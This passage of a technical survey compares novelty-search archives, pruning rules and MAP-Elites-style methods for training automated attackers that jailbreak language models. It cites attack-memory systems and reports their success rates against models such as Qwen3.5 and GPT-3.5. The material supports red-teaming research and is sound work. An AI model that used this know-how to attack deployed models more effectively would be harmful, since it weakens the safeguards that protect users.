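Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) point out in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* that the same candidate gets different scores in different generations. Novelty search is therefore nonstationary in the same sense as an attacker's novelty reward. Selection still works because the program recomputes every score first, so a candidate gets no credit for having been novel 50 generations ago.

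Selection in the five-step version also depends only on the order of the scores. If every novelty score fell to a tenth of its value, the same candidates would survive. In a weighted sum of success and novelty, that drop would cut novelty's influence to a tenth.

A policy, by contrast, carries its old rewards in its weights. Suppose an attacker chooses between two kinds of attack, A and B. It has learned to write A 99% of the time, but A's novelty has since fallen and B now earns Δ more. Under the simplified rule that Sinha and colleagues derived, the balance shifts at this rate:

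d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = −2 · p_A · p_B · Δ

At 99% A, the rate is about 0.02Δ, compared with 0.5Δ for a policy that writes both equally often. Returning from 99% to 50% takes eight times as long as returning from 90%. The return from 99% also takes as long as the original rise from 50% did, if A's earlier lead was the same size. Sampling adds to the delay, since most groups of 16 would contain no B.

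A population in the same position recovers faster. In their maze experiments, Doncieux and colleagues keep 100 candidates and produce 200 offspring per generation. Suppose 99 candidates are of kind A and one is of kind B, every parent leaves two offspring of its own kind, and B stays more novel. The number of Bs then triples each generation, growing from 1 to 81 in four generations. The large number of As does not slow this growth.

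The policy is slow to change because its weights retain what it learned earlier, but the same weights let it write attacks for a request it has never seen. A population of prompts has no earlier training to undo, but it needs a new search for each new request.

Doncieux and colleagues found that a moving reward can even help a population. They produced 5,000 mutated offspring from each candidate and counted where they landed on a 50 × 50 grid, to measure how much of the behaviour space the offspring reached and how evenly. The tasks were a maze and a robotic arm that pushes a ball, with 20 runs each. Partway through, they replaced the population with random candidates. Both measures soon recovered when the set of possible neighbours kept changing, but stayed low when they froze the set.

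They argue that every area loses novelty once the population has settled there. The surviving lineages are those whose offspring can move far away, so selection favours the ability to change. However, freezing the set also removed the current population from the comparison, which let candidates crowd together without a penalty. The experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of a fixed archive. An attacker trained as a single policy has no competing lineages, so there is little reason to expect a moving reward to make it more adaptable in this way.

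### How populations lose variety

The rule that penalises crowding can also make the search lose a new area it has just found. If 20 offspring reach the area together and all score zero, the program may discard them all. The archive may keep a record of the area, but parents normally come only from the population, so the search cannot resume from that record.

Novelty search soon discards the candidates it finds, which causes trouble when success is fragile, meaning that few variants of a successful candidate still work. Doncieux and colleagues suggest this is one reason novelty search produced less adaptable candidates than selection for performance in some experiments with walking robots and narrow corridors. They also suspect that one maze study's population of 25 was too small. An attack on a strong target may be just as fragile. If only 2% of its variants still work and it leaves two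 offspring per generation, it needs about 25 generations to produce one working variant. Novelty search will probably have discarded it by then, while selection for success would have kept it.

A population can also miss most of the space because of how the program measures distance. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, tested this with behaviours that lie along a flat spiral. Near its outer edge, two points on neighbouring turns can be 0.06 apart in a straight line but 5.7 apart along the curve. Straight-line distance makes the inner turns look crowded, and with one of the study's two ways of encoding candidates, mutations also tended to push the candidates outward.

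Salehi and colleagues ran 20 searches without an archive for each combination of distance measure and encoding. Only searches that measured distance along the curve and had unbiased mutations covered the whole spiral. With an unlimited archive, searches covered it even with straight-line distance and biased mutations. As the outer turns filled up, the population moved back towards the centre, then outward again, in swings that shrank over time. Searches with small archives failed, and *BR-NS* (2021) likewise attributes cycling to a badly chosen limit on archive size.

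This finding complicates the usual explanation of the archive. Lehman and Stanley say the archive prevents the search from returning to old areas, whereas Salehi and colleagues argue that a large archive eventually sends the search back, and that this is often desirable. Both can be true because, under the k-nearest-neighbour rule, a fixed attack's reward never rises in an append-only archive, but its rank can rise if rewards elsewhere fall further. Selection then favours returning to the less crowded parts of an old area.

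Cosine similarity between embeddings has the same limitation as straight-line distance, because it doesn't measure how many rewordings separate two attacks. An attacker is less likely to get trapped than a population on a spiral, since it can write an unrelated prompt at any time. But if the embedding model places two different tactics close together, the second still gets too little novelty reward.

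### Coverage in long runs

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx assert that novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space in the long run. This is useful because a program can't sample behaviours directly and has to choose networks and see what they do.

Uniform sampling alone would be a poor result for red teaming. If attacks succeed in 1% of the space, about 1% of attempts would succeed. The search would also sample unreadable text in proportion to its share of the space, and covering an embedding space uniformly might not cover different tactics equally.

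Adding success to the reward changes where the search settles. If the reward is an attack's success score S multiplied by its distance from its neighbours, the search keeps moving to the area with the highest reward until the reward is the same everywhere. In D dimensions, halving the distance between neighbours takes 2^D times as many entries, so the density of entries becomes proportional to S^D. In two dimensions, an area where S is 0.9 would end up 2.25 times as dense as one where S is 0.6, and in ten dimensions about 58 times as dense. This rough calculation suggests that multiplication, which protects against useless novelty, could still leave the harder kinds of attack thinly covered. Rewarding only novelty, and only for attacks above a success threshold, would spread entries evenly across the region above that threshold.

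Behaviour spaces usually have limits, such as the walls of a maze. Doncieux and colleagues found that populations under novelty search kept moving after reaching those limits, because some areas were always less crowded than others. They also tested a reward for distance outside the region already explored. This reward first pushed candidates to the borders, then favoured those whose offspring stayed there, and the range of behaviours their offspring could reach shrank. The mean-similarity rule in curiosity-driven red teaming also pushes attacks outward and leaves gaps unfilled, so this result is consistent with the stagnation that Zhao and colleagues describe.

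Text embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on a sphere, so they satisfy the assumption of a bounded space. But the packing argument shows that the sphere may have far more room than a training run can use, so an attacker may never reach the stage that Doncieux and colleagues studied. They also assume that small mutations can carry a lineage from one area to another. A success requirement can block that movement if failed attacks separate the areas where attacks work. Novelty search keeps unsuccessful candidates as stepping stones, but a strict threshold would remove them.

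### When the archive stops improving

Wiegand studied whether novelty search keeps discovering new territory or eventually converges. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, treats the archive, not any single candidate, as the thing the algorithm improves, and describes it with three definitions:

- An archive is an ε-cover of a space if every point in the space is within ε of some entry.
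- It is an ε-packing if every two entries are more than 2ε apart.
- It is an ε-net if it is both an ε-cover and an (ε/2)-packing, so it covers the space without wasting entries.

With k = 1 and a fixed threshold ε, an archive approaches an ε-net. The program admits only candidates more than ε from every entry, so all entries are more than ε apart and the archive is an (ε/2)-packing. Once no more candidates qualify, every point is within ε of an entry, so the archive is also an ε-cover. In a bounded space, this happens after a finite number of entries.

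Wiegand also tested an unbounded five-dimensional space. Mutation added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate, k was 3, and the threshold stayed at 0.45. Each version ran 50 times for 500 generations. All seven versions with a separate population, which had 2 to 16 parents and 8 to 32 offspring, met Wiegand's test for convergence. A version that drew parents at random from the archive did not meet it in that time. This suggests that using a separate population can explore the space less effectively than drawing parents from the archive. Wiegand explains that a small population may be far from the archive's outer edge, where unexplored space begins.

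The measurements weaken this conclusion. The test for convergence is whether the packing estimate overtakes the cover estimate, but Wiegand defines the packing estimate as half the largest distance between two entries. That measures how wide the archive is, while packing is defined by the smallest distance. If the program computed what the paper describes, a rising estimate means that the archive was still spreading outward.

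Most of Wiegand's assumptions also fail for a trained attacker:

| Assumption | Attacker with a novelty reward |
|---|---|
| A fixed threshold controls entry | Curiosity-driven red teaming stores every attack, including copies, so its archive need not be a good packing |
| New candidates are small changes to old ones | One sample can differ completely from the last |
| Distance applies to the candidates themselves | Distance applies to the prompts, and many different weights can produce the same prompt |
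| Every point in the space is worth covering | A tester mainly wants to cover successful attacks |

One part of the theory still holds, because adding an entry to an append-only archive can never make its cover worse. But an archive of every attack could cover the embedding space well and contain few successes. If the archive stores only successes, it can cover only the successful areas that the attacker has found, and neither the threshold argument nor Wiegand's experiment shows that an attacker would find them all.

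### Getting lost in very large spaces

Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, describe a common objection to novelty search, which is that in a space with many dimensions, almost any change is novel and the chance of finding something useful is tiny.

The usual reply is that the search takes place in the space of behaviours, which a designer can keep small. For example, a network that navigates a maze may have many weights, but its behaviour can be described by the two coordinates of its final position. This reply is weaker for text, because even the intrinsic dimension that Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated for a model like DiveR-CT's is far more than two.

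Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, reply that the search can also cope with many dimensions by covering a large space loosely. They cite an experiment in which the descriptor recorded nearly all of a robot's path in 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved mazes consistently. But the robot could move only a short distance between recorded positions, so the numbers were far from independent.

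A third reply is that novelty search accumulates skills. Once robots have crashed into every nearby wall, a robot can do something new only by avoiding walls. Velez and Clune tested this by placing 50 networks that novelty search had evolved to solve the hard maze in a new maze more than twice as wide. These networks explored significantly more of the new maze than random networks did, and evolution that started from them found new goals faster. Networks evolved for closeness to the goal did about as well, so the skills were not unique to novelty search. But it took 306 runs to get 50 networks that way, because most runs failed to solve the first maze.

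The skills argument depends on an environment that makes novelty hard to earn. If the maze had no outer wall, a robot could keep earning novelty by wandering off in new directions without learning to use the corridors. Text is similarly unbounded, because an attacker can always write another unfamiliar string of words. Penalties for gibberish and requirements for success therefore have to make novelty hard to earn.

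Lehman and Stanley, who invented novelty search, also acknowledge its limits. In their 2011 work, they tested evolved programs on 360 random mazes, with ten runs per method on each. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than selection for closeness or random selection, but its success rate also fell as the mazes became harder. The methods reliably solved few mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps. For spaces with large uninteresting regions, Lehman and Stanley suggest restricting which behaviours can count as novel, much as a success threshold does for attacks.

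Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, concede that novelty search may get lost in especially large spaces, so they add a human guide. The guide picks promising behaviours from a small set on a screen, and the program then runs a short novelty search from them. In the deceptive mazes, this was three to four times as fast as novelty search alone, and eight to ten times as fast in clock time. A tester could similarly guide an attacker by choosing which unsuccessful attacks to develop further, although judging whether a failed prompt is promising may be harder than judging a robot's path.

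## Admitting, forgetting and pruning archive entries

Hong et al. and Zhao et al. compare each new attack with every attack their attacker has written. A program could instead admit only some attacks to the archive, or delete old entries to make room for new ones. Both options change reward drift. An attack's reward falls more slowly if fewer copies of it enter the archive, and rises again if the program later deletes those copies.

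### Why an archive cannot simply grow

Searching a larger archive takes longer. In *BR-NS*'s robot experiments, computing novelty took nearly four times as long with a limit of 6,000 entries as with a limit of 2,000. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, used KD-trees to make the search time almost negligible. KD-trees divide the space into regions so that a search can skip most entries. But their behaviour vectors had only two coordinates, and KD-trees save little time when vectors have hundreds.

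Search time matters less in red teaming because running the models takes far more computation. A full DiveR-CT run generates 512,000 attacks, and comparing each one with all earlier attacks requires about 131 billion comparisons, or roughly 10^14 arithmetic operations. A target model with 7 billion parameters needs more than 1,000 times as many operations to write a 20-token answer to every attack.

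Near duplicates are a bigger problem, at least if the archive has a size limit. If rewordings of one trick fill 900 places in a 1,000-entry archive, only 100 remain for everything else. The rewordings can also fill all 16 places in a 16-neighbour comparison, so other similar attacks don't affect the reward.

Entries also go out of date when developers update the target. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an attacker trained through self-play, reports that its attacks succeed up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. If a set of attacks succeeds 40% of the time on an old model and 20% on a new one, at least half of the old successes no longer work. While they remain in the archive, they still lower the novelty of similar attacks, so a reworded version that gets past the updated target would earn little novelty even though it shows the developer's fix was incomplete. A tester can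 avoid this by rerunning the stored attacks after each update and removing those that fail.

### Rules for admission

An entry threshold admits only attacks whose novelty exceeds a set value, which keeps out near duplicates but can also stop reward drift too early. The attack from the earlier example has a similarity of 0.2 to every other entry, so its novelty, measured as the average distance to the 16 nearest entries, starts at 0.8. Each copy that enters the archive lowers its novelty by 0.05. If every copy enters, novelty reaches zero after 16 copies. With a threshold of 0.5, only six copies enter, and every later repeat still earns 0.5.

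Novelty search avoids this weakness by also counting the current population as neighbours. For a trained attacker, a threshold works better with the single-most-similar rule, under which the first copy lowers the attack's novelty to zero.

Random admission gives every attack the same small chance of entering, however novel it is. Gomes and colleagues added 6 of 200 candidates (3%) per generation in their main comparison. At that rate, an attacker would have to repeat an attack about 530 times for 16 copies to enter and its novelty to reach zero. The drift is slower than with a full archive, but it does not stop early. Under the mean rule, random admission changes little on average, because the mean over a random sample of attacks is close to the mean over all of them.

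### Rules for removal

Deletion makes reward drift run backwards. Suppose the program deletes one of an attack's k nearest neighbours, which has a similarity of s to the attack. The next most similar entry, with a similarity of s′, takes its place, and the attack's reward changes by

ΔB = (s − s′)/k

Under the k-nearest-neighbour rule, deleting an entry can only raise an attack's reward or leave it the same. Under the mean rule, if an archive has t entries with an average similarity of m to the attack, deleting an entry with similarity s changes the reward by (s − m)/(t − 1). The reward rises if the deleted entry was more similar to the attack than average.

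Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, use a fixed-size archive in their maze-robot experiments. Once the archive is full, a new entry replaces the least novel one if the new entry has a higher novelty score. Each entry keeps the score it received on arrival. Such an archive gradually fills with outliers. In red teaming, these could include gibberish, while more ordinary attacks would drop out of the archive and count as novel again.

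Random deletion and a sliding window, which always deletes the oldest entry, restore the reward for an abandoned attack at different speeds. Suppose an archive has 1,000 entries, the latest 100 are copies of one attack, and the attacker then moves on to unrelated attacks. With a sliding window, the abandoned attack's 16-neighbour reward stays at its minimum for 984 more attacks, then recovers completely over the next 16. With random deletion, the number of copies takes about 1,830 attacks to fall to 16, and the reward then recovers gradually. Beutel and colleagues use a sliding window of ten batches for the curiosity-driven method, and one of Punjwani and Goldblum's experiments uses a sliding window of 4,096 solutions.

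Merging near duplicates saves space, but it can also raise rewards. If the program merges 16 copies of the attack in the earlier example into one entry, the attack's 16-neighbour novelty rises from 0 to 0.75. The program can prevent this by storing the number of copies with the merged entry and counting the entry that many times when it finds the 16 nearest neighbours.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) keeps the better of two similar entries, so a new controller replaces the closest one in the archive if it scores higher. Each controller has two scores, and the program gives one priority so that entries do not replace one another in a cycle. A chain of replacements can still move an entry far from where it began. If each replacement turns the entry's vector another 20° in the same direction, after four replacements the entry is 80° from the original attack, and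 the distance between them has risen from 0 to 0.83.

A program can also multiply stored novelty scores by a factor below 1 at each step, which imitates the usual fall in novelty without recalculating it. This decay does not directly affect the reward for a new attack, because that reward depends on distances rather than stored scores. But if the program uses the scores to choose which entry to delete, decay makes it more likely to delete older entries, and the archive behaves much like a sliding window.

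### Cycling through four of ten families

Suppose there are ten families of attack, with success scores falling in steps of 0.05 from 0.95 for the easiest to 0.50 for the hardest. The archive is a sliding window of three entries. An attack earns a novelty reward of 1 if its family is absent from the archive and 0 otherwise. Its total reward is this plus its success score. Even the hardest family earns 1.50 when absent, more than any family that is present, so the best choice is always the easiest absent family.

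The attacker writes attacks from families 1, 2 and 3, then 4. Adding family 4 pushes family 1 out of the archive, which raises the reward for family 1 from 0.95 to 1.95, so the attacker returns to it. That pushes out family 2, and the attacker keeps cycling through families 1 to 4 in order, never reaching the other six. Every attack earns the full novelty reward, so a tester who monitored only that reward would not notice the problem.

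Changing which entry the program deletes does not help, because three entries can cover at most three families, and at least one of the four easiest is always missing from the archive. The table compares the deletion rules for an attacker that always makes the choice with the highest reward.

| Archive rule | Families reached | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack enters, no limit | 10 | Writes each family once, then repeats family 1 |
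| Entry threshold or merging, no limit | 10 | The same, with only ten entries |
| Random admission of 3%, no limit | 10 | Repeats each family until a copy enters, and reaches family 10 after about 300 attacks |
| Latest three entries | 4 | Cycles through the four in order |
| Three entries, random deletion | 4 | Moves among the four in an irregular order |
| Three entries, least novel replaced | 4 | Repeats family 4 |
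| The same, with decaying scores | 4 | Cycles through the four in order |

When the program replaces the least novel entry, the attacker gets stuck on family 4. A new attack enters the archive only if it scores higher than the lowest stored score. The first three entries all have stored scores of 1, and family 4 also scores 1, so it never enters and the attacker earns 1.80 from it every time. Decay lowers the old scores, which lets family 4 in but restarts the cycle.

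A window of nine entries is the shortest that lets the attacker reach all ten families. With that window, the attacker would keep cycling through them, whereas with an unlimited archive it would write one attack from each family and then repeat the easiest. A tester who wants to reuse the attacker might therefore prefer the window of nine, though in practice the number of families is unknown and copies take up some of the places in the window.

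### Archive use and stale scores in maze experiments

Gomes and colleagues tested admission rules on simulated robots in six mazes. They combined six values of k, from 1 to 199, with three archive settings: no archive, an archive that gained the six most novel candidates in each generation, and one that gained six candidates at random. They ran each combination 30 times per maze, or 180 times in total, and did not limit the archives' size. They measured the share of runs that solved the maze and how evenly the candidates covered 100 equal regions.

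Random admission generally gave the highest success rates, and it covered the mazes more evenly than novelty-based admission at every value of k. Lehman and Stanley had earlier suggested something that could explain this, which is that an archive admitting only highly novel candidates may penalise new areas that the search should explore further. The best values of k ran from 5 to 100 with random admission, from 15 to 100 with novelty-based admission, and from 5 to 15 without an archive. Adding 2, 6, 10 or 14 candidates per generation made no significant difference to success.

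With k = 5 and no archive, the success rate did not differ significantly from the best rate with either kind of archive. This does not show that an attacker could do without an archive, because novelty search still compares each candidate with the 199 others in its population, while an attacker without an archive has only its current batch. No archive had a size limit, so the experiment also provides no evidence about deleting entries.

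In *Maze Navigation using Neural Networks Evolved with Novelty Search and Differential Evolution*, Mason, Duggan and Howley (2018) studied what happens when a program keeps old novelty scores. In differential evolution, each member of the population holds one solution and replaces it only when it finds a better one. If "better" means more novel, a solution that was unusual when it first appeared keeps its high score and blocks newer ones, even after the search has found many similar solutions.

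Mason and colleagues tried two remedies. One multiplied every stored score by a decay factor each generation, and the other recalculated every score each generation. The table shows how many of 40 runs failed to solve each maze.

| Stored novelty scores | Normal maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 4 | 14 |
| Multiplied by 0.99 | 1 | 2 |
| Multiplied by 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Multiplied by 0.2 | 4 | 25 |
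| Recalculated | 0 | 1 |

A factor of 0.99 halves a score in about 69 generations, and a factor of 0.8 does so in about three. A factor of 0.2 removes most of the score in one generation, and on the hard maze it did worse than leaving the scores unchanged. The best factor differed between the mazes, and Mason and colleagues found it only by testing seven values.

Recalculation needed no such tuning. On the hard maze, it cut the evaluations needed to reach the goal from 138,801 to 28,179, whereas a factor of 0.99 cut them to 54,517. Recalculation raised the time for a full run from 119 to 136 seconds.

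The scores in this experiment belonged to solutions that the search was still optimizing, not to entries used only for comparison. The closest equivalents in red teaming are a replay buffer and a fixed-size archive that deletes entries based on their stored scores. In both cases, the program can recalculate novelty from embeddings it already has, so there is little reason to use decay.

### Replacing the archive with a learned estimate

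*BR-NS* replaces the archive with the kind of prediction error that Yardımcı used as a novelty signal. One network keeps fixed random weights, and a second learns to match its output on the behaviours the search has found. Across 20 runs in a simple maze, BR-NS and an archive of up to 10,000 entries both eventually covered the whole space, though BR-NS took slightly longer.

The harder task was to make a simulated four-legged ant visit three areas of a large maze. The behaviour descriptor recorded 16 positions along the ant's path, stored as 32 numbers. The archives gained ten entries per generation, up to a limit of 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000, and each version had three runs.

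To detect cycling, the study recalculated the novelty of one generation's population in later generations. With all three limits, the novelty of old populations tended to fall and then rise, in one case above its starting value. This is direct evidence of reward drift reversing. Larger archives appeared to reduce the problem, and the learned estimate had less of it than any archive.

Despite the cycling, every version solved the task within the first hundred generations, and even the smallest archive would not have been full until generation 200. Coverage was similar for all the methods, with a slight advantage for the largest archive.

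A learned estimate has no deletion rule, but it may still forget. The program trains the second network only on the latest generation, and neural networks often lose what they learned earlier when they train on new data. Salehi and colleagues raised this concern about such estimates a year later. In red teaming, old attacks could then count as novel again, with no deletion for a tester to inspect.

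### When returning to old areas is useful

*BR-NS* treats cycling as a failure, but in their later spiral experiments, Salehi and colleagues argue that the archive matters more for correcting biases in the search than for preventing a return to old areas. For example, the spiral tended to pull the search outward, and a large archive reversed that pull once the outer turns filled up.

A small archive cannot do this, because the program deletes entries before enough of them accumulate. With random admission and deletion, archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries failed to cover the spiral. Covering it consistently took more than 1,000 entries, for a population of only 30. Salehi and colleagues designed the spiral to produce this bias, so these numbers are not a guide to how large an archive of attacks should be.

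In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that a state must never count as novel again once an agent has visited it, because otherwise the agent can keep collecting rewards by cycling through a few familiar states. Their agent, JAMEL, explores web applications. A step earns a reward of 1 if it runs code that no earlier step has run, and 0 otherwise. The record of code already run stays in place when the browser returns to the start page.

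Tian and colleagues tested JAMEL on ten applications that it had not seen in training, with 50 steps each. It earned an average of 20.7, compared with 8.4 and 5.9 for two open agents that shorten their histories. An agent that used a Gemini model and kept its full history, including screenshots, earned 20.9. They suggest that discarding history made the two open agents stall. But the agents also differed in their models and training, and no experiment restored the novelty of old states, so the results do not test the rule directly.

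The two arguments are compatible, because an agent can return to an old area without earning a new reward. JAMEL passes through familiar screens without reward to reach new ones. On the spiral with an unlimited archive, the population returns to the centre even though the program deletes nothing, but in the ten-family example the attacker returns to family 1 only because the program has deleted the record of it.

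The rule against restoring novelty also assumes that the environment stays the same. It suits an application whose code does not change and where the program can check exactly which lines have run. If developers update a target, an old attack may be worth trying again, which is a reason to restore its novelty.

### Evidence from attacks on language models

The evidence above on admission, stale scores and cycling comes from simulated robots and an abstract spiral, and JAMEL explores web applications, so none of the archive findings comes from attacks on language models. No published study appears to have tested pruning directly in red teaming by training attackers with the same novelty reward but different deletion rules.

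Researchers have instead tested memories that give the attacker examples or strategies to reuse, whereas a novelty archive steers the attacker away from its entries. A finding about which entries to delete from one may therefore not apply to the other.

The closest experiment is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*. Their system, MemoAttack, stores each new attack strategy on probation and makes it active if it works. It retires strategies that stop working, but occasionally retries them and reactivates any that succeed. Those that keep failing become candidates for deletion.

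Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 150 harmful requests to Qwen3.5. The full version succeeded on 140. Without these rules for admission and retirement, it succeeded on 123, and the average number of attempts per success rose from 12.1 to 21.2. This is good evidence that managing a memory helps an attacker succeed. But the experiment removed all the rules together and did not vary the memory's size, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from deletion.

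*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared rules for replacing examples in a short list within the attacker's prompt. The main targets were versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The table shows results for the standard version, averaged over three sets of starting examples with 1,000 attempts each.

| What a new success replaces | Success rate | Unique prompts |
|---|---|---|
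| The oldest example | 54.2% | 40.3% |
| The newest example | 63.1% | 94.2% |
| The least effective example, if the new one is better | 85.2% | 57.1% |

Replacing the oldest example gradually removes all the examples that people wrote, so the attacker ends up imitating its own output. Replacing the newest keeps most of the original examples, which may explain why far fewer prompts were repeats. But the share of unique prompts was nearly the same under both methods when Mehrabi and colleagues attacked GPT-Neo, a text model. It was 93.8% when new successes replaced the oldest example and 94.4% when they replaced the newest.

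The ranking by success rate also depends on the experiment. When *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) repeated the comparison on several language models, replacing the oldest example succeeded about 47% of the time on average, and replacing the newest only about a third of the time.

There is less evidence on how memory size affects attacks. *RedAgent* (2024) limited its memory to 0, 10, 25 or 50 entries in attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding entries made the attacker more efficient, but too many could make it less effective. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) and *Agent Against Agent* (2026) found that removing the entire memory lowered success rates, by 26 percentage points in *AutoRedTeamer*. These results don't show which entries to delete.

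*RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a program that stores sequences of attacks and answers as a tree and regularly removes branches with low success rates, though a removed pattern can return later. This keeps the attacker from wasting attempts on approaches that rarely work, which is useful in a memory of strategies. The same rule would be risky in a novelty archive because the removed approaches would look new again, and an additive reward would then give the attacker credit for repeating them.

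A direct test of pruning could train several copies of the same attacker, one with a full archive, one with a sliding window, and one with a merged archive that keeps counts. The tester would record how many families of successful attack each copy found and how often it returned to a family after the program had deleted that family's entries. The size limit would need to be low enough to matter but high enough to avoid the problem in the ten-family example. At DiveR-CT's rate of 256 attacks per step, a window of 1,000 entries would cover fewer than four of the 2,000 training steps.

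## Comparison with quality-diversity algorithms

Quality-diversity algorithms look for a collection of solutions that differ in kind, each as good as possible for its kind. Unlike novelty search, they use solutions' success to guide the search throughout. MAP-Elites, the one most often applied to red teaming, sorts attacks into the cells of a grid, and each new attack competes only with the one already stored in its cell. It does not reward attacks for their distance from past attacks.

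### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced the algorithm. A designer chooses a score to maximise and a few behaviour descriptors, then divides each descriptor into categories or intervals. For red teaming, the descriptors might be the type of harm and the style of the attack. Ten categories of each give a grid of 100 cells. The program then works as follows:

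1. Write some starting attacks, score them, and place each in the cell that matches its descriptors.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and mutate a copy of its attack.
3. Send the new attack to the target and score the answer.
4. Find the cell that the new attack belongs in, which may not be its parent's.
5. Store the attack if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant. Otherwise, discard it.
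6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a role-play attack about fraud scores 0.7 and enters an empty cell. The program mutates it into a role-play attack about privacy, which scores 0.5 and enters another empty cell. A second role-play attack about fraud then scores 0.6. The program discards it because the first fraud attack, which is in the same cell, scored higher. The privacy attack stays despite its lower score because the program only compares attacks in the same cell.

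Keeping the weaker privacy attack can help later, because a poor solution in one cell of the grid can lead to a good one in another. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of the best solutions in a neural-network task and found that the lines of descent often crossed several distant parts of the grid.

Some cells may stay empty. Either no solution fits them or the search has failed to find one, and the grid doesn't show which.

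### A moving bar instead of a moving score

An attack's average score against a fixed target and judge stays the same throughout the search, but the score that the attack has to beat to enter its cell changes.

Suppose an attack scores 0.8 for success and has a similarity of 0.3 to the closest attack in the archive. With a distance reward based only on the most similar archived attack, it earns 0.8 for success and 0.7 for novelty the first time, then 0.8 and 0 when the attacker repeats it. Similar attacks also lose some of their novelty reward, whatever their style or topic. In MAP-Elites, the attack fills an empty cell, and a later attack in that cell must score above 0.8 to replace it. A repeat still scores 0.8, so the program discards it. The other cells are unaffected.

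The two methods also treat paraphrases differently. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.9 to the original earns a novelty reward of only 0.1. In the grid, it replaces the original if it scores 0.81, regardless of similarity.

Mouret and Clune argue that the grid in MAP-Elites makes the search easier to predict than novelty search, which can cycle between areas. MAP-Elites picks parents evenly from the filled cells and never empties a cell, so only the number of filled cells and their scores change.

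However, because the score needed to enter a cell never falls, one lucky result can keep better attacks out. Suppose the program scores each attack 1 or 0 based on a single answer, and ten attacks that each succeed 10% of the time reach the same cell. There is a 65% chance that at least one scores 1. No later attack can then enter the cell, even one that always succeeds. Averaging the scores of several answers per attack reduces this problem.

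### Rewarding improvement brings the moving reward back

MAP-Elites can keep its scores fixed because it mutates stored attacks at random and doesn't learn from a reward. If a learner earned a reward for improving the archive, the same attack would earn less once the score to beat in its cell had risen.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022) study this kind of reward in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*. Their search draws candidate solutions from a normal distribution, ranks them by improvement, and shifts the distribution towards the highest-ranked ones. A candidate's improvement is f − t, where f is its score and t is the threshold for its cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this objective non-stationary.

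CMA-ME, an earlier method, measures a candidate's improvement over the best score found so far in its cell. If a cell's best score is 0.3 and a new candidate scores 99, the improvement is 98.7. The next candidate in that cell might score 100, but its improvement would be only 1, so the search tends to leave a promising area just after finding it.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis's method, CMA-MAE, raises the bar more slowly. When a candidate beats the bar, the program updates it to

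t ← (1 − α) · t + α · f

The archive learning rate, α, is between 0 and 1. If the bar starts at 0, an attack that scores 0.8 raises it to 0.8 when α is 1, but only to 0.08 when α is 0.1. Repeating the attack then earns 0 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. The table shows what the attack earns each time.

| Appearance of the attack | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
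| 1st | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2nd | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 11th | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 101st | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0 |

This drift depends on which cell an attack falls into, not on its wording. At a rate of 0.1, a different attack that scores 0.8 in the same cell also earns 0.72 if it comes second, but a near copy that falls into an untouched neighbouring cell earns the full 0.8.

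A bar that rises slowly can also let a worse attack replace a better one. After the first attack has raised the bar to 0.08, an attack that scores 0.3 beats the bar and replaces the first attack in the cell. For this reason, *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) recommends keeping a separate record of the best solutions.

The slow bar is most useful when many candidates have the same score, as when a judge scores many attacks close to 1. If every attack scores 1 and every bar starts at 0, an attack in a cell that the search has visited n times earns (1 − α)^n, so attacks in the least-visited cells earn the most. At α = 1, an attack in any visited cell earns nothing, whether the search has visited that cell once or a hundred times. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove that, for any α strictly between 0 and 1, CMA-MAE moves towards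 less-visited areas when all scores are equal.

The proof assumes that the search uses only the ranking of the improvements. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning also responds to their size, so this incentive would fade as the bars approached 1 unless the program rescaled the rewards.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested five rates on numerical tasks with a grid of 100 × 100 cells. The table gives the percentage of cells filled after 10,000 iterations. In the plateau task, every solution within a set range has the same score.

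| Archive learning rate | Sphere task | Plateau task | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 19.5 | 66.3 |
| 0.001 | 79.4 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| 0.01 | 83.3 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| 0.1 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 78.9 |
| 1 | 43.5 | 34.0 | 76.0 |

Both extreme rates did badly on the first two tasks, but changing the rate a hundredfold between those extremes made little difference. The robot arm can reach only about 80% of its cells, which leaves little room for results to differ between rates.

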